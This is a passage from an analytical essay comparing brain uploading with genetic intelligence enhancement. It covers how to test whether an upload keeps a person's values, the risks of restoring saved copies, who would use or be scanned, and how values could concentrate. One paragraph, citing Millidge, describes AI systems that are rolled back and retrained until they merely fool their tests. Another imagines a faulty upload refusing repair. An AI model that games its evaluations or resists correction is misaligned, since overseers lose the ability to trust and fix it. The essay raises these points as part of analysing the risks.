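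The self-consistency benchmark has a worse weakness, which is that a language model can come close to passing it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate the person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the imitations chose the same answer as the real person 69% of the time. The people themselves repeated 81% of their answers two weeks later, so

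score = 0.69 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.85

In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it survey answers as well as interviews, but no data from anyone's neurons. The match rose to 73%, compared with 80% for the people themselves, for a score of about 0.91 (73 divided by 80).

A high match rate may also depend little on information about the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built imitations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by how close each imitation's answer was to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. The imitations scored 75%, but a model given no information about the person scored 73%, and random answers scored 63%. The correlation between the imitations' answers and the people's averaged only 0.20.

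An upload with a stranger's drives could likewise do well on questions that most people answer the same way. A better test would use questions on which people differ, and would measure how much closer the upload's answers were to the father's than the answers of a model with no information about him.

Questionnaires could still be useful for uploads despite these results. A language model can look for the answers in a transcript, but an upload would have only what the scan preserved. If it gave the father's answers without having been adjusted to do so, that would be good evidence that his opinions had survived. Matching answers would be no evidence if engineers had adjusted the upload to produce them, so the engineers would have to set aside some questions, without seeing them, until they had finished.

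### Choices under pressure

Park and colleagues' participants also played five games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share or whether to trust someone. The imitations were much worse at predicting these choices. In the later version, their typical error was 27% to 29% of the scale, about the same as the 28% error from guessing that everyone would behave like the average player. The players' own choices differed by 21% between sessions. What people said about themselves evidently didn't help the model much in predicting what they would do with money.

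A choice that requires sacrifice is harder to imitate than an opinion. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study*, a paper on testing self-control, notes that behavioural tasks depend less on self-knowledge and the wish to look good than questionnaires do, but are often less reliable. With an upload, the team could get around this by giving it the same choice a hundred times, restoring it to the same saved state before each trial so that it remembered none of the others. But if the choice was frightening or painful, the team would be putting someone through it a hundred times.

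The upload might also take the stakes less seriously. Brunet conjectures that a copy that believes it can be reset will, over time, become less cautious and committed than someone whose mistakes are permanent. A danger that would have tested the father's courage might not worry the upload much if it knew it had backups.

### What friends and relatives notice

Ruth knows her father better than any psychologist does, but a short conversation might not be enough for her to detect a change. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of three friends chatted by text for up to ten minutes. One friend had to work out which of the other two was a particular person and which was impersonating that person. They were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing, and those who were wrong were 72% confident on average. In a second experiment, friends and colleagues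 of one of the researchers tried to tell him apart from an AI that had access to ten years of his messages. They succeeded in 13 of 20 rounds, which could also have been luck. In the games between friends, people often relied on vocabulary and typing habits, and seldom on values.

People do seem better at detecting an imitation of someone they have known for a long time. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed people a volunteer's real replies to questions mixed with replies from several language-model imitations. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real reply more often than any one imitation. Five strangers, given only a short profile, often preferred an imitation. The study excluded close relatives, who would presumably have done better than the friends. But both studies used language models much weaker than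 today's, so imitations are probably harder to detect now.

People who see someone regularly have more evidence to judge by. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study in low-income French schools, found that teachers' reports were more closely related to pupils' behaviour and school results than a behavioural task was. But according to Brunet, no published study has had people interact with a copy of someone for weeks or months, as Ruth would.

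Questionnaires can therefore show whether the upload still has the father's beliefs, and choices that require sacrifice can show whether it acts on them. Over months, Ruth might notice a loss nobody had thought to test for, such as that the upload no longer asks about her work. She might also imagine a loss because the idea of an upload disturbs her. If the upload passed every formal test and she still said her father was gone, the team should look for a fault before deciding she was wrong.

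### Waiting for enhanced children to grow up

An enhanced child has no original to be compared with, so researchers would have to compare groups, ideally enhanced people with their unenhanced siblings. Full results would take about twenty years, and clinics would probably not stop work in the meantime. If they produced 1,000 enhanced babies in the first year and 20% more each year after that, there would be nearly 190,000 enhanced people by the time the first 1,000 turned twenty.

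Researchers could learn something sooner about gains of up to about 15 IQ points by studying living people who have very high polygenic scores by chance. But nobody knew these people's scores while they were growing up, so studying them can't show how children are affected by knowing that their parents chose them for their intelligence. Teachers could report on enhanced children from about age five, although some very able children hide a lot from adults.

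Another approach is to raise intelligence slowly. In the online discussion *People who want genius superbabies*, one advocate of enhancement said they would ideally raise it by about 10 IQ points per generation, so that people could see how each step turned out. Another participant was not worried about a gain of that size, because many people are already 10 points cleverer than that participant and don't seem worse in other ways.

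Small steps would limit the damage but also make it harder to detect. If intelligence has a genetic correlation of −0.1 with compassion, as guessed earlier, a 10-point gain would lower average compassion by only about 0.05 SDs. To have a good chance of detecting that, researchers would need more than 5,000 enhanced people and as many others for comparison. The predicted fall in distress is about twice as large, so about 1,500 people in each group would be enough.

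At this rate, a gain of 50 points would take 150 years if generations are thirty years apart. That might suit a society that can wait, but it would be too slow for people who want enhanced thinkers to help make AI safe.

### Restoring a saved copy

Beren Millidge points out that AI developers can pause a system, return it to an earlier saved version, or start several copies from the same point and treat each one differently, and that nobody can do these things with a human brain. He thinks any technology that could do them with a living brain would be more or less equivalent to uploading.

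Unlike an enhanced person, an upload could be checked against a saved earlier copy and replaced by it. If a lonely year left the father's upload bitter, the team could pause it, compare it with the copy saved on the first day, and start that copy with better company. The restored upload would remember nothing of the year, and the bitter one might object to being replaced. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer backups at different intervals, and more frequent backups would mean losing less memory.

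A backup can't repair a fault in the original scan. If the scan never recorded how many serotonin receptors the father's cells had, every saved copy would lack that information. Engineers could build a better model from the old scan, but they would have to guess what the scan left out.

Trying again and again until a version passes is also risky. Millidge warns that when developers keep rolling an AI back and retraining it, they may remove the fault or may only produce a system that fools their test. The same could happen with uploads even if none of them tried to deceive anyone. Suppose that 95% of versions are faulty, and that the test catches nine in ten of those and passes every good one. Then

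share of passing versions that are faulty = (0.95 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.66

The version that finally passed would have a two-thirds chance of being faulty. A second, equally accurate test that missed different faults would reduce this to about 16%.

Anyone who can restore an upload can also alter it. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an upload until somebody pays a ransom. They also note that someone could easily replace every neuron of one type with a different version while the upload was running. A thief with a stolen copy might not need to change any neurons. He could try to persuade the copy to betray its family and, if he failed, restore it to its earlier state and try a different argument. Unlike a living person, the copy wouldn't remember the earlier attempts and grow suspicious. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would give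 him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Linssen and Koene suggest that the law could give uploads ownership of the hardware they run on, much as people own their bodies. This would protect uploads from their operators, but it might also let a faulty upload refuse repair because it saw nothing wrong with itself.

### Could a society take genetic enhancement back?

An enhanced person has no earlier, unenhanced version to go back to. Millidge asks what a society would do if one in ten of a highly enhanced generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. The society could hardly kill them, imprison them for life or forcibly re-educate them without doing something terrible.

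The participants in *People who want genius superbabies* disagree about whether a society could gently undo enhancement. One says that we obviously can't take enhanced people back once they exist. The advocate of 10-point steps replies that nobody should kill them, but that regression to the mean, the tendency of exceptional parents to have less exceptional children, would remove most of the effects in one generation. The first participant answers that if everyone were enhanced, the first enhanced generation would want children like themselves, and would refuse if their parents called enhancement a mistake and asked for normal grandchildren.

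The advocate's claim about genetics is too strong. Very clever parents usually owe part of their high scores to luck or upbringing, which their children don't inherit, and this causes much of ordinary regression. A gain that comes entirely from selected genes behaves differently. If the effects of the genes add up,

child's expected gain = (mother's gain + father's gain) ÷ 2

Someone with a 50-point gain who had children with an unenhanced partner would pass on an average of 25 points, and the grandchildren would get 12.5 if those children also had unenhanced partners. But two parents with 50-point gains would pass on all 50. People tend to choose partners with a similar education, so many enhanced people would probably marry each other, and the effects could last for generations even if no one tried to preserve them. A side effect that depended on a rare combination of variants would disappear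 faster, because each generation reshuffles the variants.

Whether enhanced people would refuse a correction probably depends on what had gone wrong. A woman whose enhancement had made her anxious might be glad to spare her children the same anxiety. If it had made her care less about other people, she might see nothing to correct, and might choose embryos that resembled her.

The participant who predicted refusal also considered a smaller first generation of perhaps a few thousand people, who might be too few to impose unusual preferences on everyone else. But many advocates hope that such people will be decisive in making AI safe, and the participant doubted that anyone could be that capable without also gaining influence over society's values. They would be adults for perhaps sixty years, and the laws they passed in that time would not be reversed just because their descendants regressed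 toward the mean.

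## Whose values would each route carry forward?

Enhanced people or uploads with that much influence would not be a random sample of humanity. Enhanced people would mostly be the children of parents who wanted enhancement and could pay for it. For uploads, someone would have to decide whose brain to scan and how many copies to run.

### Who would use genetic enhancement?

Embryo screening costs as much as $50,000 in the United States, plus thousands more for IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). The companies that offer it say they have scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents. Scoring will probably get cheaper. The price of sequencing a genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2000 to about $100 now, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. But IVF still costs about $15,000, hardly less than 25 years ago,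 and requires the woman to have weeks of hormone treatment and two minor operations. Only 2 to 3% of American babies are born through IVF.

Far more people say they would use screening if these obstacles disappeared. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,823 American adults and asked each about one of embryo screening, gene editing or SAT preparation courses. Respondents had to assume that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. For the two genetic services, they also had to assume that the service was safe and that they were already having IVF. On average, they said they were 43% likely to use embryo screening, 34% likely to use gene editing and 69% likely to use a course. Of those asked about embryo screening, 38% put their likelihood above 50%.

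If 38% of couples having IVF selected embryos for intelligence, roughly one American baby in 100 would come from a selected embryo. If each of these babies gained five IQ points, their generation's average would rise by only 0.05 points. But the group would not be typical, because people with a degree were more willing to use screening than people without one (48% compared with 40%). Meyer and colleagues warn that the gains could build up over generations in families that already have advantages.

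In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024), 72% of 1,435 American adults approved of embryo screening in general, but only 30 to 36% approved of using it for traits rather than health, according to a review, *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*. Support also depends on what people have just read. In a second survey, approval was 28 percentage points lower among people who saw a list of possible problems at the start than among those who saw it at the end, Medical Xpress (2024) reports. Most of the difference came from people who were unsure rather than people who disapproved.

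People's answers about testing may also be a poor guide to how they would use the results. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked 735 Americans whether they would test embryos for various risks, and 65% said they would test for low IQ and 58% for antisocial behaviour. The team gave another 732 people information about pairs of embryos and asked them to choose. A raised chance of low IQ made people 32 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo, and a raised chance of antisocial behaviour made them 36 points less likely, close to the 40 points for heart disease. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* reports a similar pattern among 623 adults in China. These choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios overstated how reliable the predictions are, but people seem to care at least as much about avoiding an antisocial child as one with a low IQ.

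The first real users may be less typical than the people in these surveys. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that because there are good reasons to be cautious about enhancement, those who go ahead anyway may be unusually ready to break norms. They might also be overconfident, or keen to enlist their children in a cause. Bans would strengthen this effect. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic embryo selection, but that the bans have loopholes, so anyone who uses it there has to be willing to look for one.

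The children would probably share only a little of their parents' readiness to break rules. If both parents are one SD above the mean on this trait, and each parent's values correlate with the child's at 0.15, such children would average at most about 0.3 SDs above the mean. Religious and party loyalties pass from parents to children more reliably, so if the first users came mainly from a few subcultures, many enhanced children would start out with those subcultures' loyalties.

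Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to be open to everyone once the expensive early stages of development are over. Offering it only to morally good people would probably be unworkable, and trying to pick them would cause justified conflict. Wide access would also make the early norm-breakers' children a smaller share of enhanced people. Attitudes can change quickly enough for this to happen. Meyer and colleagues mention a 1969 poll in which most Americans objected to IVF. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60% supported it and would consider using it.

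### What parents can buy

Orchid Health scores only health risks. Herasight adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus also offers eye colour, hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. The Heritage Foundation's *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* says that the companies' lists include traits related to personality, but NPR names none, and the closest on Nucleus's list seems to be ADHD. Parents who care most about avoiding antisocial behaviour therefore apparently cannot buy a prediction of kindness, although they can buy one of IQ.

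Parents also have to decide how much each score matters, and some will leave this to the company. Herasight combines disease risks into a longevity index, and another company, Genomic Prediction, has an overall health score. If thousands of couples followed the same index, a few employees' judgement about how to weigh cancer against depression would affect which children were born.

The predictions may also be less accurate than parents think. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ. Nucleus plans to appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Martschenko and Trejo (2026), a bioethicist and a sociologist, call most of what such companies sell "little more than snake oil", but they expect unequal access to matter more as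 the scores improve.

Accuracy also depends on ancestry, because most of the available DNA data come from people of European descent. By Herasight's own figures, choosing among five embryos can cut a child's risk of diabetes by 47% in a European family, but by 29% in an African one. One recent score for cognitive ability was about 66% as effective among African Americans as among people of European descent. At that rate, a choice that gained six IQ points in a European family would gain about four in an African American one.

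A two-point difference between two groups' IQ gains would hardly matter, but the same ratio would be serious if the gains were large. Suppose two groups start with an average IQ of 100, and enhancement gives one group 50 points and the other 33. About 25% of the first group would then have IQs above 160, compared with under 4% of the second. If people with such IQs came to run laboratories and governments, far fewer of them would come from the second group. Collecting more DNA from other populations would narrow the gap, and it would be fairer to wait for those data before attempting large gains than to correct the gap afterwards.

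### Could parents select children who agree with them?

In an online discussion of enhancement, one critic imagined a girl called Sally whose very conservative parents select her for conformity and social anxiety, so that she will keep the family's traditions. With an ordinary temperament, Sally would be outraged to learn of this, but the traits her parents chose might keep her from ever complaining, even if she was unhappy. The critic argued that people can escape indoctrination but can't rewire their brains, and wanted to ban research into the genetics of such traits.

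Benson-Tilsen replied that parents already try to make their children kinder or braver, and that leaving a child's temperament to chance isn't especially fair. This doesn't fully answer the critic, because chance isn't guided by anyone's wishes and so doesn't push a whole generation towards the opinions of the people already in charge.

The practical reply is stronger, because today's scores barely affect personality. Even a perfect score built from common variants would explain only 4.8% of the differences in agreeableness. If parents picked the most agreeable of ten embryos,

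gain ≈ 1.54 × √(0.048 × ½) ≈ 0.24 SD

If siblings' agreeableness correlates at about 0.2, the selected child would have only about a 58% chance of being more agreeable than a sibling from a randomly chosen embryo. Parents who selected equally for agreeableness and intelligence would get about 70% of the gain in each that they could get by selecting for it alone, so a gain of five IQ points would fall to three and a half. Agreeable people also don't necessarily share their parents' beliefs, so Ruth's parents could have chosen their most agreeable embryo and still have raised a daughter who left their religion. Strict household rules would probably do more than embryo selection to make a child obedient.

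A government could be more persistent than a couple, but even if it made every family choose the most conformist of ten embryos, it would need about four generations to move the average by one standard deviation, assuming conformity is as hard to predict as agreeableness. Editing might be faster. Another participant in the discussion warned that a package of personality edits could create a group that sustained itself without coercion, because its members would marry each other. This is less likely given the evidence that people hardly choose partners by personality. A closed religious community might be an exception, because its members marry each other whatever their personalities.

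In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen compares parents' right to choose a child's genome with freedom of speech, but allows exceptions. A state could forbid parents to make a child so disagreeable and so careless that psychopathy was likely, for example by combining one-in-a-billion disagreeableness with one-in-600 lack of conscientiousness. Parents could still choose one-in-40 disagreeableness with one-in-six lack of conscientiousness, perhaps hoping for an artist. The two examples are about six and two standard deviations above average in disagreeableness, which leaves a wide range of worrying cases between them undecided.

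A state could also forbid selecting for obedience so extreme that the child could not speak without permission. The system depends on children growing up and testifying about what their parents chose, so that later parents can avoid the same mistakes. Sally could speak, but her parents selected her to approve of what they did, so her testimony would be worth little. A rule against selecting for conformity at all would protect the testimony better. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think clinics should offer very obedient children and, after talking to the critic, agreed to think more about banning research into traits that an oppressive regime could exploit.

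### Would the range of minds narrow?

Many parents would avoid embryos with a high risk of autism, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Some of the respondents to these surveys may also worry that screening would make humanity less diverse, a concern that Furrer and colleagues list. Robert Power and colleagues found in 2015 that Icelanders who belonged to artists' societies had slightly more of the variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The effect was tiny, explaining well under 1% of the differences between people, but if screening reduced these variants, a society might have fewer artists and dissenters without anyone knowing why.

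Embryo selection would leave most of the variety in place. Suppose every couple picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explains 10% of the variation in some trait. This would remove about two-thirds of the score's variation among siblings. But that variation makes up only 5% of the trait's total variation, so the trait's standard deviation would shrink by less than 2%. If parents wanted different things, even more variety would remain.

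Rare conditions could decline much faster than ordinary variety. Screening companies claim that selection can reduce the risk of schizophrenia by as much as 58%. If they are right and everybody used it, prevalence might fall from 10 in 1,000 people to about 4. Few people who have watched a son develop schizophrenia would regret that. Autism is harder to judge, because the same diagnosis covers people who never speak and people who would not want to be otherwise, and a score for overall risk does not separate them well. Benson-Tilsen's principle would let autistic parents choose an autistic child and let any parents refuse to intervene. Those rights would keep some kinds of mind in the population that most parents would avoid.

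### Who would be scanned first?

The Visible Human Project, which published the first detailed digital images of a whole human body, began with Joseph Paul Jernigan, a murderer whom Texas executed in 1993. He had agreed to donate his body. Technicians froze it, cut it into more than 1,800 slices and photographed each one. The project chose him because his body was intact and available, not for his character.

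The first people to upload might be whoever was available. Since scanning destroys the brain, most volunteers would be dying, and those with dementia would be poor candidates. Some would be rich enough to pay for the procedure, and others might have a skill that an employer or an army wanted to copy. People who distrusted the technology, or thought that it killed the person and produced an imitation, would stay away, so their values would be missing from the first uploads.

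A person might not own the copies made from a scan of his brain. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that John Moore did not own cells that doctors had taken from his spleen and turned into a patented cell line, although he could sue them for not telling him what they planned. If courts treated brain scans the same way, a company could own a man's upload and decide how many copies of him to run, although the upload, unlike the cells, could object.

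Giving uploads legal ownership of themselves would prevent the worst abuses, but it would not make them representative. An upload who did not want to be copied would remain one person, while one who wanted a thousand copies who shared his opinions could make them if he could afford the computers. Over time, most uploads would be people who like copying themselves, even if no employer ever selected the most productive.

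### How many people would the uploads represent?

A large number of uploads might come from very few people. One way to measure this is the effective number of people,

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of squared shares)

where each share is the fraction of all running uploads that come from one original person. Suppose that 10,000 uploads come from 1,000 people. If each person has ten copies, each share is 0.001, and the effective number is 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.001²) = 1,000. Now suppose that 9,000 of the uploads are copies of Ruth's father and the other 1,000 are spread over the remaining 999 people. His share is 0.9, and the others add almost nothing to the sum, so

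effective number ≈ 1 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 1.2

The uploads would still come from 1,000 different people, but two picked at random would have an 81% chance of both being copies of Ruth's father. If the uploads could vote, his views on religion would win every election in which his copies agreed.

The effective number falls quickly as one person's share of the uploads grows. It would be about 93 if that person supplied a tenth of them, and 4 if he supplied half. A law barring anyone from supplying more than 1% of running uploads would prevent any single person from dominating and guarantee an effective number of at least 100, though that is still only as many people as a small village.

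The effective number is based only on whose brains the uploads came from, so it misses that copies would come to disagree as they lived different lives, and that two people with separate brains may agree about everything. Concentration also matters less for values that nearly everyone shares. If Ruth's father is kind, 9,000 copies of him would be kind too. Concentration is most dangerous for questions on which decent people disagree, and for any fault in his scan, which all 9,000 copies would have.

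Enhancement would concentrate values much less than uploading would. Each new child normally has a different genome, so 1,000 children would be 1,000 different people even if all their parents had used the same clinic. Benson-Tilsen's principle would even allow people to clone themselves. But a clone would have its own childhood and, like an identical twin, could end up with quite different values, whereas a fresh copy of an upload would start with all of the original's opinions.

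### People who were not chosen

Most people would be neither enhanced nor uploaded, and would have to hope that enhanced people and uploads treated them well. They could hope to persuade the next generation of enhanced people. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina, and as adults they travelled the northern states arguing for abolition. Their father, a judge, owned slaves until he died in 1819. If he had been uploaded, he might have kept owning slaves for as long as the law allowed.

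Uploads could therefore slow moral change that depends on new people replacing old ones. If half the American voters in 2021 had been uploads of people from 1958 who had never changed their minds, approval of marriage between black and white people would have been 49% instead of 94%. Some would surely have changed their minds, as many living people did. But an owner who restarted an upload every morning from the same saved state could keep its opinions unchanged, perhaps for centuries.

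Enhancement is likely to be better for outsiders if many kinds of families use it and the enhanced children grow up among everyone else. Outsiders might then have enhanced friends, and their own children could marry enhanced people and pass on some of the gains. It would be worse for outsiders if a few rich families or a single government controlled it, especially if the genetic scores were less accurate for people of outsiders' ancestry. Even then, those in control could not be sure the enhanced children would take their side.

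Uploading is likely to be better for outsiders if they have a say in who is scanned. Voters could choose an adult by their record, such as a nurse who had treated difficult patients fairly for thirty years, but an embryo has no record to judge. They could also choose by lottery. If 1,000 people were picked at random from the public and each was copied the same number of times, a view held by 30% of the public would usually have between 27 and 33% support among the uploads. However, only people willing to have their brains destroyed could enter the lottery, so it could not be fully representative.

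Some outsiders depend on one particular adult. A disabled woman whose father has promised to look after her might be safer with a faithful upload of him than with brilliant strangers, because the upload would remember the promise. But he would need to control his own time, since a company that owned him could keep his copies working instead of letting them visit her.
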